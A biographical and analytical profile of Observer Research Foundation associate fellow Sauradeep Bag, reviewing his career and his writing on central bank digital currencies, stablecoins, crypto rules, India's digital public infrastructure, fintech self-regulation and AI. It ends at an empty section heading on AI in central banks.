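# Sauradeep Bag: career and research at the Observer Research Foundation

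## Who is Sauradeep Bag, and how did he come to technology policy?

Sauradeep Bag is an Associate Fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank based in New Delhi. He writes about financial technology, digital currencies, the digital systems that governments build for public use, and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of his published work consists of short articles on ORF's website, where more than 40 appeared between July 2022 and April 2025.

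ORF dates from the 1990s. Its aims, according to its World Economic Forum profile, include to "aid and impact policy formulation" and to give direction to Indian foreign policy, so it seeks to influence government as well as study it. *Navigating Megatrends for 2026* (Stirling and Karacsony, 2026), the first issue of an ORF quarterly, lists offices in Delhi, Mumbai and Kolkata and two overseas affiliates, ORF America and ORF Middle East. ORF publishes signed work with a notice that the views are the authors' own, so Bag's articles present his arguments and not ORF's positions.

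Research titles on ORF's staff list include research assistant, junior fellow, associate fellow, fellow, senior fellow and distinguished fellow. The list doesn't describe their duties, but the names suggest that an associate fellow ranks somewhat below the middle. Bag's work gives a fair idea of the job, as he writes articles under his own name, contributes to joint publications and has co-edited two collections of essays.

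Fintech, short for financial technology, means both financial services built on new digital technology and the firms that provide them. An app that approves a small loan within minutes is fintech, and so is the company behind it.

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems on which both government and private firms can build services. *Decoding DPI* (2024), an announcement by the Indian business school IIM Bangalore of an event with ORF, divides DPI into three parts: identity systems, fast payment systems and secure systems for sharing data. A bank could use these to check who a customer is, move the customer's money and obtain records that another institution holds. According to the announcement, India was the first country to establish all three. India's best-known payment system is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts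 by phone.

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that a central bank issues and owes to the holder, as with a banknote. The balance in an ordinary bank account is also digital, but a commercial bank owes it to the customer. India's CBDC is the digital rupee, issued by the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). ORF Middle East's *Editors’ Note* to the quarterly's third issue, from mid-2026, puts the number of countries developing a CBDC at 146, which is not the number where people can already spend one.

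### Education and earlier work

According to his profile on the website of the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, Bag has a master's degree in finance from the University of Edinburgh's business school. His other profiles don't mention the degree, and no other information about his education is public.

His work before ORF is almost as thinly documented. Both the Moroccan profile and ORF Middle East's *Sauradeep Bag* list work in the startup ecosystem, impact investing and international development. Their wording is nearly the same, so they probably draw on one biography and don't independently confirm each other.

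"Startup ecosystem" could cover founding a company, funding one, or working for an organisation that advises founders. Impact investing means putting money into businesses or funds to produce a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. An impact investor might, for example, back a lender that serves small shops which banks turn away, and then track both the repayments and the number of shops reached. International development is the broad field aimed at raising living standards in poorer countries.

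Bag's public profiles do not give his first degree, his earlier employers or the year he joined ORF, and they do not date his Edinburgh degree or his jobs. His earliest listed article at ORF is from July 2022, but ORF also publishes outside contributors, so he may have written for it before joining the staff. He held his present title by May 2024, when the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, included it in its online profile *Sauradeep Bag*.

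Why he moved into policy research is also undocumented, but the titles and dates of his publications suggest a route. His first listed articles, in the second half of 2022, were about the digital yuan, the digital rupee and a possible reserve currency for the BRICS group of emerging economies. During 2023 he went on to cryptocurrency rules, the digital rouble and the use of UPI for sending money home from the Gulf. AI did not appear in a title until January 2024, although ORF had filed a September 2023 article on China's technological strength under AI. He appears to have moved from new kinds of money to the technology underneath them and then to wider technology policy, a natural path for someone with a finance degree.

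### His post, centre and location

Sources disagree about which ORF research centre Bag belongs to. The Lowy Institute placed him at the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology in May 2024, as did ORF's staff list in May 2026 and ORF Middle East in July 2026. But a Deccan Herald opinion article about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which he wrote with Sameer Patil, describes him as an Associate Fellow at the "Centre for Digital Societies". The article discusses India's Union Budget for 2025, which dates it to early 2025, between the May 2024 and May 2026 affiliations.

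The second centre did exist. The World Economic Forum's page *Anirban Sarma* lists Sarma, a senior fellow at ORF, as the centre's director. ORF's page *Anirban Sarma* now lists him as director of the "Digital Societies Initiative", so ORF has probably renamed the centre.

The newspaper may have listed the wrong centre for Bag, but he more likely spent time at the Centre for Digital Societies around early 2025 and then returned to the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, though ORF has published no notice of either move. The byline names Patil as director of the latter centre, and he would presumably have noticed if his co-author's affiliation was wrong. Bag's subjects do not settle the question, because Sarma's unit covers AI and DPI, while Bag has also written on security questions such as the financing of war with bitcoin. The evidence that he is currently at the Centre for Security,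 Strategy and Technology is much firmer.

Bag's profiles don't list the city where he works. ORF has its headquarters in New Delhi, but limited evidence suggests that he is based in Mumbai. In spring 2025 ORF's page for its Mumbai office featured one of his articles, though this is weak evidence because the same selection included work by a colleague from Kolkata. The essay collections he co-edited also grew out of an event in Mumbai, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

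Bag still held the post in July 2026. By then he had also co-written *Energy and Tech* (2026) with Kuehn, Ganapathy and eight others. It is the third issue of the ORF quarterly, which covers digital currencies, AI, quantum computing and energy. There is no public sign that he has since left the post.

### How the profiles describe his interests

ORF Middle East lists his interests as fintech, emerging technologies and finance. The current version of the Lowy Institute's *Sauradeep Bag* lists digital currencies, emerging technologies and digital public infrastructure (DPI), under the broader heading of technology, economic development and public policy. The two descriptions are compatible, since digital currencies and DPI both fall largely within fintech and finance. Lowy's is the more useful guide to what he writes about, and it fits the one article of his that the institute lists, on whether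 there is a blueprint for a successful central bank digital currency.

Neither list includes AI by name, though "emerging technologies" presumably covers it. A reader who relied on the profiles would underestimate how much of his writing since 2024 is about AI.

### What he has published

Most of his work appears in Expert Speak, ORF's series of short, signed policy articles. ORF translates many of these into other Indian languages and keeps a separate author page for each language. The figures below come from his English page, *Sauradeep Bag*, and its Hindi and Bangla counterparts as they stood in May 2025, with translated titles matched by subject and date.

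| Language | Entries | Different titles | Period | Titles on neither of the other pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English ("featured") | 23 | 23 | October 2023 to April 2025 | 6 |
| Hindi | 44 | 35 | July 2022 to February 2025 | 16 |
| Bangla | 14 | 14 | March 2023 to April 2025 | 2 |

The three pages list about 45 separate works, not counting repeats and translations. All are Expert Speak articles except one issue brief, a longer ORF format, on India's Open Credit Enablement Network as a model for financing small businesses in emerging economies. The pages credit Bag with a co-author on only three articles, one each with Patil, Ayjaz Wani and Jenna Stephenson.

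No single page covers all his work. The English page is a selection of featured articles and omits everything from his first fifteen months of listed work. Of its 23 titles, eight are about AI and nine are about digital currencies, crypto or blockchain-based finance. The rest cover payments, credit, financial regulation and the national budget. Adding the earlier articles from the Hindi page shifts the balance heavily towards finance. On the English page, his subject changes abruptly in January 2024. The seven earliest articles, up to 22 January, are all about digital currencies or crypto, and the next five, from 30 January to the end of July, are all about AI.

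The dates can also be misleading, because a translation carries the date on which ORF posted it. Where an article appears on both the English and Hindi pages, the Hindi version came two days to two weeks later. Bangla versions took about two to three months. An article on AI and the armed forces, for instance, is dated 30 January 2024 in English, 8 February in Hindi and 25 April in Bangla. ORF's *Digital Rupee* topic page dates the English original of Bag's digital rupee article to 31 October 2022, but the Hindi page lists the same title in November 2022, January 2023 and July 2023, so one article appears there three times. Because translations were posted later, his first listed piece, dated 5 July 2022 in Hindi, may have come out slightly earlier in English.

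Those counts do not include his work since spring 2025. ORF Middle East lists an article on United States crypto policy from August 2025 and another on the design of China's CBDC from January 2026. It also lists *Brave New World*, the technology chapter in the first issue of the quarterly, with Sarma as lead author and Bag as one of four contributors. The chapter covers AI, quantum computing, digital currencies and nanotechnology. The credits do not divide these subjects among the five writers, so the arguments are joint, even on subjects Bag usually writes about.

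### "Hope in the Horizon"

Bag also co-edited *Hope in the Horizon* (Kesarkar-Gavankar, Bag and Gupta, 2025), the second volume of a series on India's youth. The book collects nine essays by other people. ORF lists the same three editors for the first volume, from August 2024.

The series came out of the ORF Spark Dialogue, a forum for young people that ORF ran in Mumbai on 9 January 2024 in partnership with the Tata Institute of Social Sciences. The essays in the second volume cover many subjects outside technology, including anaemia among Indian women and water and sanitation in marginalised communities. Two are close to Bag's own field, Swarali Bhutekar's on bringing women into digital finance and Tenzin Karma's on digital payments for foreign visitors to India. In their joint introductory note, the editors urge young Indians to see themselves as leaders in building the nation and present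 the essays as offering "plausible solutions" to policymakers.

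## What does he argue about digital currencies and crypto?

Bag has written about digital currencies for longer than about any other subject. In 2022 he presented central bank digital currencies (CBDCs) as governments' answer to private digital money. By 2026 he thought stablecoins, privately issued tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, had overtaken CBDCs. He has asked for privacy protection throughout. He mostly describes the trade-offs well, but he gets some laws and dates wrong, and his recommendations are often too general to act on.

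### How the payments differ

Suppose a customer in Mumbai owes a shopkeeper 500 rupees.

If she pays by bank transfer, she spends a deposit, which is her bank's promise to pay her. Oxera's *Central Perks?* describes this kind of private money as an IOU that people trust they can exchange at face value for central bank money. After the transfer, her bank owes her 500 rupees less and the shopkeeper's bank owes him 500 rupees more. The two banks then settle with each other, normally through their accounts at the central bank. A UPI payment also moves a bank balance.

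To pay with a retail CBDC, which the public can hold, she first swaps part of her deposit for digital rupees in a wallet on her phone. The RBI now owes her that money instead of her bank. When she pays, the digital rupees move to the shopkeeper's wallet, and the RBI owes him instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) explains that settlement is almost immediate because the tokens are themselves the money and don't represent cash stored elsewhere.

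If she pays with a stablecoin, she buys tokens, usually priced in dollars, from an exchange. The issuer promises to hold matching reserves. She sends the tokens to the shopkeeper's wallet, and a network of computers checks the transfer and records it on a shared ledger called a blockchain. The shopkeeper now has a claim on a private company, and he must sell or redeem the tokens to get rupees. If holders doubt the reserves, they may all try to redeem at once, as in a bank run. Bitcoin moves in a similar way, but it has no issuer or reserves, so its price floats.

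### The case for a digital rupee

In *The Digital Rupee*, which ORF published in October 2022, Bag argues that stablecoins changed the case for a central bank digital currency (CBDC). He concedes that a good digital payments system could already do most of what a CBDC promised, especially in India. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin were too volatile to threaten a national currency. Stablecoins removed that volatility, and by his figures their total value had reached $167 billion in 2022. He warns of weak identity checks, possible runs, and a central bank losing some control over monetary policy.

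The risks are real, but they don't make a strong case for a digital rupee. Someone who buys a dollar stablecoin usually wants dollars or wants to trade crypto, and a digital rupee helps with neither. It competes more closely with cash and UPI. Governments can also regulate stablecoins without issuing a digital currency of their own.

Bag recommends that India launch two versions of a digital currency, one for the public and a wholesale one for payments between banks. He suggests tiered wallets, similar to Nigeria's, for different types and volumes of transaction. He also proposes a "data trust", a body that would protect transaction data while sharing some of it to help design policy. He does not say who would run the trust or what data the tax authorities and police could see, and those details would decide how private the currency was.

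The RBI began its retail pilot on 1 December 2022 with four banks, according to Gateway House's *India’s Digital Rupee* (2022). The main difficulty has been demand. Babuji K (2025), who spent 35 years at the RBI, describes in *Between UPI and Cryptos, India's Digital Rupee Fights for Relevance* a currency competing with both crypto and a payment system that Indians already use fluently. BRICS Info's *BRICS reality* (2026), a summary of an Indian newspaper report, puts the pilot at $111.8 million in 2025. That figure should be treated with caution because the same summary credits a cross-border platform with $980 billion of Chinese transactions, many times what specialist sources report. Still, the pilot is clearly small for a country of India's size.

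In an article for the Lowy Institute, written after mid-2023, Bag reports that the digital rupee had reached one million transactions in a day. He adds that banks reached that number by paying salaries and benefits into their employees' digital wallets, so the milestone may be weak evidence of wider adoption. In *Future-proofing the digital rupee*, which ORF published in December 2023, he urges readers to follow changes in regulation as closely as changes in technology.

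### Motives, inclusion and privacy

In the Lowy article, Bag argues that there is essentially no blueprint for a successful CBDC, because governments want different things from one. Nigeria wanted to bring more people into the financial system. China wanted to centralise a payments market that Alibaba and Tencent dominated. India also cited financial inclusion, and the threat cryptocurrencies might pose to its monetary sovereignty. The point is sound, though not original to him. The Reserve Bank of India's *Concept Note on Central Bank Digital Currency* (2022) opens by observing that motives depend on each country's needs.

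His main evidence is the contrast between Nigeria, where less than 0.5% of the population used the eNaira, and China, where he reports transactions of 1.8 trillion yuan "in June 2023". The Chinese figure is almost certainly a running total up to mid-2023, although his wording suggests a monthly one. China Observers, using central bank data, put the total at about 16.7 trillion yuan by the end of November 2025, more than 800% above 2023, and that growth rate fits only if 1.8 trillion was the earlier running total. The later total covers 3.4 billion transactions, an average of about 4,900 yuan each. That is much more than an ordinary shop purchase, so salaries, business payments or government spending probably account for much of the value.

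Bag describes a "Catch-22" in using CBDCs for financial inclusion. The people they are supposed to reach often lack the smartphones and internet connections needed to use them. He expects cheaper phones and wider coverage to ease this access problem. But Nigeria's experience suggests that demand is also a problem, since many people who could use a CBDC see no reason to.

He recommends strong privacy protection, limits on government control, and CBDCs that add to existing forms of money without replacing them. Without these, he argues, people will not trust the currency. The IMF similarly warns that using the data trail from a CBDC could weaken trust in central bank money, although it accepts that the data could help policymakers. It is more optimistic than Bag and thinks good design could protect privacy better than private payment systems do.

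Bag has not fully resolved this tension in his own proposals. In October 2023 he explored whether CBDC data, combined with strict reserve requirements for banks, could help control inflation. More detailed data would be more useful for that purpose but would make the currency less private. He also doesn't say which government powers he would limit, such as the power to freeze a wallet or to see who paid whom.

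### Rules for crypto in India

In a 2023 article for ORF, Bag argues that India could lead the world in regulating decentralised finance (DeFi), which means lending, borrowing and trading through programs on a blockchain, without a bank or broker. He draws on two official studies. In one, the US Treasury warned that many DeFi projects ignored money-laundering rules and were vulnerable to theft. In the other, the Bank of France discussed making the underlying systems safer by either certifying public blockchains against minimum security standards or moving financial functions to private blockchains run by trusted firms.

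His most specific recommendations are that India should start with security standards and then require DeFi platforms to verify their customers and report suspicious transactions. He notes that India had already imposed similar duties on crypto exchanges and other intermediaries in March 2023.

DeFi is harder to regulate than an exchange, which is a company with staff and an address, because a DeFi program can keep running with nobody in charge. Bag acknowledges that decentralisation makes regulation hard, but his proposal assumes that each platform has an operator who can check identities. The proposal could work for the companies behind the websites and apps that people use to reach DeFi, but it would do much less to regulate the programs themselves.

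He also says that India's large unbanked population makes DeFi attractive. This is doubtful, because DeFi loans usually require the borrower to put up crypto as collateral, and few people without a bank account have any. The Catch-22 he describes about phones and internet access also applies to DeFi.

India has not taken the lead he hoped for. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, a legal guide, it still has no specific rules for DeFi and relies on existing rules for payment systems and financial intermediaries. Britain, whose stablecoin plans Bag covered in November 2023, has moved further on regulating them. The Bank of England (2026) has set out how it will share regulation of the largest stablecoin issuers with the Financial Conduct Authority. Bag's basic complaint that India needs clearer crypto rules therefore still applies.

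### China's digital yuan and the dollar

Bag has written about the dollar since his first ORF article. In the English version, published on 27 June 2022, he presents the digital yuan as another step in China's effort to get its currency used abroad, and asks whether it threatens the dollar. In April 2023 he asked a similar question about Russia and China together.

In *BRICS’ reserve currency*, Bag (2023) argues that Russia and China lead the move away from the dollar because of their rivalry with the United States, while India, Brazil and South Africa have backed the group's statements for their own reasons. This distinction has held up well for India. A later Lowy Institute article on BRICS and the dollar reports that India paid for some Russian energy in yuan but openly opposes de-dollarisation and dismisses talk of a common BRICS currency.

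His fullest discussion of the subject is *China's Evolving CBDC Architecture*, from January 2026, which ORF Middle East republished. China had just begun paying interest on the digital yuan (e-CNY), at rates linked to ordinary demand deposit rates. Bag expects this to encourage the currency's use in China and, to a lesser extent, abroad. He describes China's approach as "cautious, incremental" and does not see a coordinated campaign against the dollar.

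As evidence, he cites the growing share of China–Russia trade settled in yuan and roubles, Chinese settlement arrangements with Gulf states, an Indian firm's purchase of Russian coal and Bangladesh's payments for a nuclear plant. These examples support his view that sanctions and convenience are driving the change. But as he describes them, they involve the yuan in general, not the digital yuan, so they show little about what the new technology adds.

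mBridge is the better test of China's ambitions. It is a platform on which banks in several countries can pay each other directly in central bank digital currencies, and it is meant to avoid the usual chain of correspondent banks, which can add cost and delay. The BIS, an institution owned by central banks, developed it with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia joined in 2024. Bag treats the BIS's later withdrawal as a sign that geopolitics limits China's ambitions.

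mBridge has grown anyway. *China is running the CBDC experiment the West designed away* (2026), from OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks, puts the platform's total settlements at about $69 billion, up from $55 billion in November 2025. The digital yuan makes up roughly 95% of that total. So mBridge is useful to China and its trading partners but not yet much of a multi-currency system, and Bag's prediction of a modest international role looks reasonable.

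He says less about how the interest payments change the currency itself. Under the new rules, digital yuan in a commercial bank wallet counts as a liability of that bank, according to Chinascope's *Xinhua* translation. Milanesi (2026), in *Public Digital Money and the Transatlantic Divergence*, defines a CBDC as a direct liability of the central bank. By that definition, much of the digital yuan may no longer be a CBDC, and paying with it is closer to the bank transfer described above. Bag notes the move from "digital cash" to "digital deposits", but he still calls the currency a CBDC and doesn't discuss who now owes the holder money.

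He may also overestimate the appeal of earning interest on the digital yuan. If it pays about the same as a demand deposit, people have one less reason to avoid it but still little reason to switch.

### The United States and Europe

In *CBDCs Across the Pond*, Bag (2025) contrasts the US ban on a CBDC with Europe's push for one. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against creating a US CBDC, citing privacy, financial stability and national sovereignty. Meanwhile, the European Central Bank (ECB) was preparing a digital euro and had allocated more than a billion euros to contracts for it.

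Bag uses this contrast to introduce a "CBDC trilemma", the idea that a central bank issuing digital money cannot fully achieve financial stability, efficiency and stable prices together. For example, the bank can always create enough money to repay worried depositors, but doing so may push up prices. This risk is greatest if people move large sums out of commercial banks and into the CBDC. A cap on each person's holdings would reduce it, but Bag does not consider one.

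His comparison also leans towards the US. He accepts that the US is protecting "financial autonomy", but says Europe's real motive is control by "central planners". Yet stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens too. Washington also has its own interest in spreading digital dollars, as Bag himself points out a few months later when he describes crypto as a possible way to reinforce the dollar's global role.

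In the article, Bag wrongly states that ECB President Christine Lagarde planned to introduce the digital euro by October 2025. Elsewhere in it, he correctly describes October as a milestone in the preparations and says the ECB could not go further without European legislation. By January 2026 he was writing that the currency was unlikely before 2030. He is right, however, that Europe remained committed. Lagarde told the European Parliament in February 2026 that the digital euro was essential to monetary sovereignty, according to *A Tale of Two CBDCs*, a blog post by the public relations firm Whitehouse Communications.

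Europe's pursuit of a digital currency was also more unusual than Bag's opening suggests. He writes that central banks worldwide were "actively pursuing" digital currencies, but OMFIF's *The ECB is forging a lonely path on CBDCs* (2024) reports a survey in which 30% of central banks were slowing their plans.

In *United States' Crypto Vision*, which ORF Middle East republished in August 2025, Bag argues that crypto had become part of American economic strategy. Two of his three main pieces of evidence are good. In January 2025 US regulators repealed an accounting rule that had discouraged banks from holding crypto for clients by making them record it as a liability on their own balance sheets. In March Trump created a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve from coins the government had seized. Before then, the government had usually auctioned seized coins.

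The third is out of date. Bag presents a bill known as FIT21 as the likely foundation of US crypto regulation, but it came from the previous Congress. He doesn't mention the two measures on which the administration's agenda rested by then, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains. These were the CLARITY Act, which the House of Representatives had passed, and the GENIUS Act, a stablecoin law that regulators had yet to implement. The Oxford post also accuses the administration of conflicts of interest and of neglecting the risks to consumers and the financial system. Bag says only that the US must balance innovation with stability, and he makes no specific recommendation.

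### His change of view on stablecoins

In his chapter for the mid-2026 issue of ORF's quarterly, Bag corrects the omission. He says in *Digital Currencies* that the GENIUS Act of July 2025 turned stablecoins from "reputational risks into regulated financial infrastructure". In 2022 he had treated them mainly as a threat that might justify a CBDC, and in March 2025 he still called their regulatory future ambiguous. He now argues that the "centre of gravity" has moved from government experiments to the market.

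His main evidence is that stablecoin transfers reached $27.6 trillion in 2024, more than Visa and Mastercard combined. This comparison is weaker than it looks because card totals mostly record purchases, while a raw total of stablecoin transfers includes traders moving tokens between exchanges and firms moving them between their own wallets. The figure shows that people use stablecoins heavily, but not that stablecoins have become a common way to pay.

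The law is better evidence for his new position, because it gives banks and businesses a new reason to trust dollar stablecoins. It also makes his 2022 worry more pressing for India, because a well-regulated digital dollar competes more strongly with the rupee than an unregulated one.

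## What does he write about India's digital public infrastructure and fintech rules?

Bag presents India's digital public infrastructure as a model other countries could adopt. He makes this case for credit in an issue brief on the Open Credit Enablement Network (OCEN), and for payments in an article on sending money home from the Gulf. The case for payments is stronger, because UPI already works on a huge scale, while there is little public evidence of how much lending OCEN has produced. Within India, he supports letting fintech firms regulate themselves as long as the RBI supervises them closely.

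### A network for small loans

OCEN, launched in 2020, is a set of open technical standards that let different companies' software work together on a loan. IIM Bangalore (2025) describes it as a digital layer connecting borrowers, lenders and "loan service providers". A loan service provider is the app between the borrower and the lender, such as an online marketplace.

Small loans are expensive to arrange. The lender has to find the customer, check her identity, judge the risk, pay out the money, collect repayments and deal with disputes. If a tailor borrows 40,000 rupees for three months at 18% a year to buy cloth, the lender earns 1,800 rupees in interest. If the paperwork and a visit to her workshop cost 2,000 rupees, the lender loses money even when she repays in full.

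With OCEN, she could apply inside the online marketplace where she sells clothes. Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system, confirms who she is. She agrees to share her bank and tax records, and an intermediary called an account aggregator passes them on. The marketplace sends her application to several lenders in a standard format and shows her their offers together. When she accepts one, the lender pays the loan into her account. The lender bears the loss if she defaults, unless it has agreed to share that risk.

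*Reimagining how India's MSMEs access credit*, from the Indian consultancy Sattva, calls this cash flow-based lending. The lender looks at the money coming into and going out of the business, so a borrower without property to pledge still has a chance of getting a loan. This lending is also an example of embedded finance, meaning financial services offered inside an app made for something else. Bag wrote an article on embedded finance for ORF in February 2023.

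### Is OCEN ready to export?

ORF published Bag's brief, *India's Open Credit Enablement Network as a Model to Empower MSMEs in Emerging Economies*, in October 2023. Micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) create many jobs with comparatively little capital, he writes, but lack of finance is among the most serious barriers to their growth. He suggests that India's recent digital infrastructure could offer new solutions.

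Bag is right that small Indian firms get less credit than they need, although the size of the gap is uncertain. An ORF article from December 2022, which isn't on his author pages, puts it at about $380 billion, and Sattva puts it at $800 billion. Neither figure measures how much of that money borrowers could repay.

It is less clear whether OCEN is the solution. BIS's *How far can digital innovation improve credit to small firms* (2025) agrees that short financial histories and a lack of collateral keep small firms from borrowing, and that better use of data could help. But it finds that technology companies still provide only a small share of the lending, and warns that digital innovation may not achieve much unless countries also tackle deeper obstacles.

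*Architecting India’s credit DPI for high-growth, employment-generating MSMEs*, from the Indian research institute RGICS, makes a criticism that is directly relevant to Bag's point about jobs. It argues that the country's credit infrastructure has so far concentrated on small, short loans that arrive instantly, and it recommends more flexible loans and small equity investments for firms that can grow and hire. The tailor's three-month loan would help her fill an order, but it probably wouldn't pay for new machines and two more workers.

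There also appears to be no public total for lending through OCEN. UPI handled 6.5 billion transactions in August 2022, according to the December 2022 ORF article, and IIM Bangalore's more recent average of 7,000 a second works out at about 18 billion a month. The ORF article predicted that OCEN could eventually reach a scale similar to UPI's, but lending is harder to expand than payments because a lender has to wait months to find out whether it made a good decision, whereas a payment is finished in seconds.

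That article also predicts that more borrowing will lead to more defaults, and it proposes online dispute resolution and a digital ombudsman. It warns that shared records could shut past defaulters out of credit. These concerns conflict because the same records that help lenders avoid bad loans also make it easier to exclude people.

To make loans like the tailor's, another country would need a digital identity system, electronic tax records and a legal way to share financial data with the borrower's consent, as well as OCEN's software standards. India is still extending these systems. In a July 2025 speech published by the BIS, an RBI deputy governor expected that adding the goods and services tax network to the account aggregator system would encourage cash-flow lending. The speech also introduced the Unified Lending Interface, a newer piece of credit infrastructure, so a government using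 India as a model now has to decide which parts to copy.

An article from GARP, an association for risk managers, questions whether other countries can replicate India's approach, since their public and private sectors differ so much. It still recommends that they study how India assesses whether low-income business owners can repay loans, which is a more realistic goal than exporting the whole network.

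### UPI and money from the Gulf

In an early 2023 article for ORF, Bag argues that UPI could change how Indians in the Gulf send money home. The United Arab Emirates supplied 18% of India's remittances in 2020–21, second only to the United States, and the five Gulf states in his figures together supplied 28.6%. About 44% of all remittances went towards supporting families.

He expects UPI to make transfers faster and more convenient, and to take business from traditional money transfer services. He wants India to help other countries build real-time payment systems by licensing its technology and advising them. The overseas arm of the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, would do this work. He also urges India to use its G20 presidency that year to promote such technology.

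However, much of what he describes was not yet a remittance service. An agreement with Mashreq Bank was meant to let Indians use UPI apps in UAE shops. Indians living in ten countries could use UPI with their foreign phone numbers, but only through an Indian bank account, so they still had to get their wages into India first. The two countries would have to connect their payment systems before a construction worker in Dubai could send money straight from his bank there to his mother's account in Kerala.

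Bag recognises this, and identifies data-sharing rules, the cost of adoption and legal obstacles as bigger problems than the technology. But he also suggests that remittances may rise because people can now pay with UPI in the UAE. That doesn't follow, because being able to pay for groceries in Dubai with an Indian app doesn't make it cheaper to send money to India.

The savings he reports are also modest. He writes that linking UPI with PayNow, Singapore's instant payment system, would cut the cost of sending money by up to 10%. On a transfer with 500 rupees in fees, that would save at most 50 rupees.

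The Singapore link opened in February 2023. According to ISAS (2023), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, six Indian banks took part at first, and four of them could handle transfers in both directions. IMPRI's *India–Singapore Fintech and Digital Payments Collaboration 2025* describes a 2025 deal to bring UPI to more than 12,000 merchants in Singapore.

UPI's success in India has still not solved the problem Bag wrote about. In a 2025 speech reported by CoinGeek, a trade site, the RBI's governor said India accounted for 48.5% of the world's real-time payments by volume, but that cross-border payments remained expensive and slow. India received about $130 billion in remittances in 2024, so even a small reduction in fees would save families a lot of money.

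### Southeast Asia and Europe

Bag returned to cross-border finance in three articles for ORF in early 2025. One, from February, is about digital payments in India and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region where India has made the most visible progress. According to a later ISAS analysis, India has linked UPI with systems in Singapore and Cambodia and is working on connections with Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam.

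Building these links one pair at a time is slow, so India has joined Project Nexus, which aims to connect many countries' instant payment systems through one network. ISAS lists Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand as the other participants. Connecting all six countries in pairs would take 15 links, but with Nexus each country needs only one connection. PHDCCI's *Reserve Bank of India and ASEAN Countries to Create a Platform* (2024), from an Indian business chamber, shows that the RBI sees Nexus as an addition to its bilateral links.

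India's role in Nexus also seems different from the one Bag proposed in the Gulf, where India would supply the technology. In Nexus, each country keeps its own system and agrees on how to connect it, which is probably easier to accept for a country like Singapore that already has a good system. The IMF (2025) compares PayNow with UPI and expects cross-border transfers by phone number to help families even more than shared QR codes for shopping would.

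Bag's April 2025 article is about Cambodia's blockchain-based finance. The country's central bank launched its Bakong payment platform in October 2020 with more than a dozen banks and financial institutions. The bank aimed to bring more people into the financial system and encourage use of the riel in an economy that relies heavily on the US dollar, according to the World Economic Forum's *How is digital currency revolutionizing Cambodia’s finance system?* (2022).

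Bakong's blockchain may be the least important part of the system for India, since UPI grew far larger without one. The Cambodia Investment Review's *Blockchain-Based Platform ‘Bakong’ Could Further Transform Financial Inclusion* reports that in 2025 analysts at AMRO, a regional economic research office, expected Bakong's long-term effect to depend more on how well Cambodia carries out its policies than on the technology. They also pointed to a lack of trust and the continued use of cash.

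His January 2025 article covers the European Union's Instant Payments Regulation, which became law in 2024. Geux and Gillieron's *Managing Risk And Reward In Instant Payments Regulation* describes an instant payment as one that reaches the recipient's account within ten seconds at any time of day. Banks and other payment providers in the eurozone had to be able to receive such payments from January 2025, and by October they also had to let customers send them at no extra cost.

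European law requires banks to offer instant payments, which Indians took up through a shared system and popular phone apps. The law guarantees that the service exists, but customers may still prefer their cards. *Instant By Default* (2025), from Vixio, a firm that tracks payments regulation, describes the effect on use as uncertain. Europe's rules are also only a partial guide for India's links abroad. According to the ECB's *Instant Payments Regulation* page, they cover transfers in euros within the EU, so they don't deal with the currency exchange that a payment from Dubai to Kerala requires.

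### Should fintech firms regulate themselves?

In 2024 the RBI published its final framework for recognising self-regulatory organisations (SROs) in fintech. These are industry bodies that write codes of conduct for their members, monitor them, handle complaints and pass information between firms and the RBI. Law.asia's *Self-regulation the key to fintech growth* lists the penalties SROs can impose as counselling, reprimands and expulsion. If a lending app hid its fees, an SRO could warn the company and eventually expel it, but only a regulator could stop the lending.

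In *Can self-regulation navigate the fintech maze in India?* (2024), Bag supports the plan with conditions. He thinks it can encourage innovation and responsible behaviour in a sector with more than 2,100 startups. But he wants safeguards against conflicts of interest and anti-competitive behaviour, clear membership rules, and independent oversight that goes beyond appointing independent directors. He also asks the RBI to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control.

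These are sensible conditions, though he doesn't say who would provide the independent oversight or what would happen to an SRO that failed. He highlights the rule that no single owner may hold more than 10% of an SRO's capital. This stops one company from controlling it, but ten lenders with the same interests could still own all of it.

His examples from other industries and countries support self-regulation less than he suggests. He cites the code of ethics for India's video streaming services as a success, but a bad decision about a programme rarely leaves a customer in debt. He acknowledges criticism that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, is too close to the industry. He also notes that Britain moved away from pure self-regulation and gave most of the work to a government-backed regulator. Britain's experience is a warning for India, and he does not explain why India should expect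 a better result.

The RBI recognised its first fintech self-regulatory organisation, the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment (FACE), eight days after his article appeared. Mondaq, a legal publisher, reports that FACE has nearly 50 members, which account for 80% of India's digital lending by volume. That is a large share for a new regulator, but five lenders founded the association, so Bag's concern about conflicts of interest already applies to it. The firms that haven't joined may also be the ones that most need supervision.

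Bag expected the fintech industry to be too fragmented for one self-regulatory organisation (SRO), and welcomed the RBI's decision to allow several. Chambers reports that the RBI has since also recognised an SRO for non-bank finance companies in October 2025 and another for payment system operators in November 2025.

At the end of August 2024, Bag also published an article on reforms at the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), covering investor protection and market integrity. SEBI regulates the country's securities markets and, unlike a fintech self-regulatory organisation (SRO), has legal powers to investigate and fine companies.

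## What has he written about AI and other emerging technology?

In two of his ORF articles about AI, one on central banks and one on credit scoring, Bag welcomes AI as an aid to human judgement but is wary of letting it decide alone. He describes the risks clearly but gives almost no figures for them or for the benefits, so it is hard to tell how much caution each use deserves.

The titles on his ORF page become more cautious in tone over time. The first two, from early 2024, are *Guardians of tomorrow*, on the armed forces, and *Pioneering progress*, on economic growth. *AI and data: A tale of necessity and constraint* followed in March, and *Balancing ambition with realism*, on AI in development, in July. Editors often write headlines, so the change in tone is only weak evidence that his own thinking changed.

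### AI in central banks

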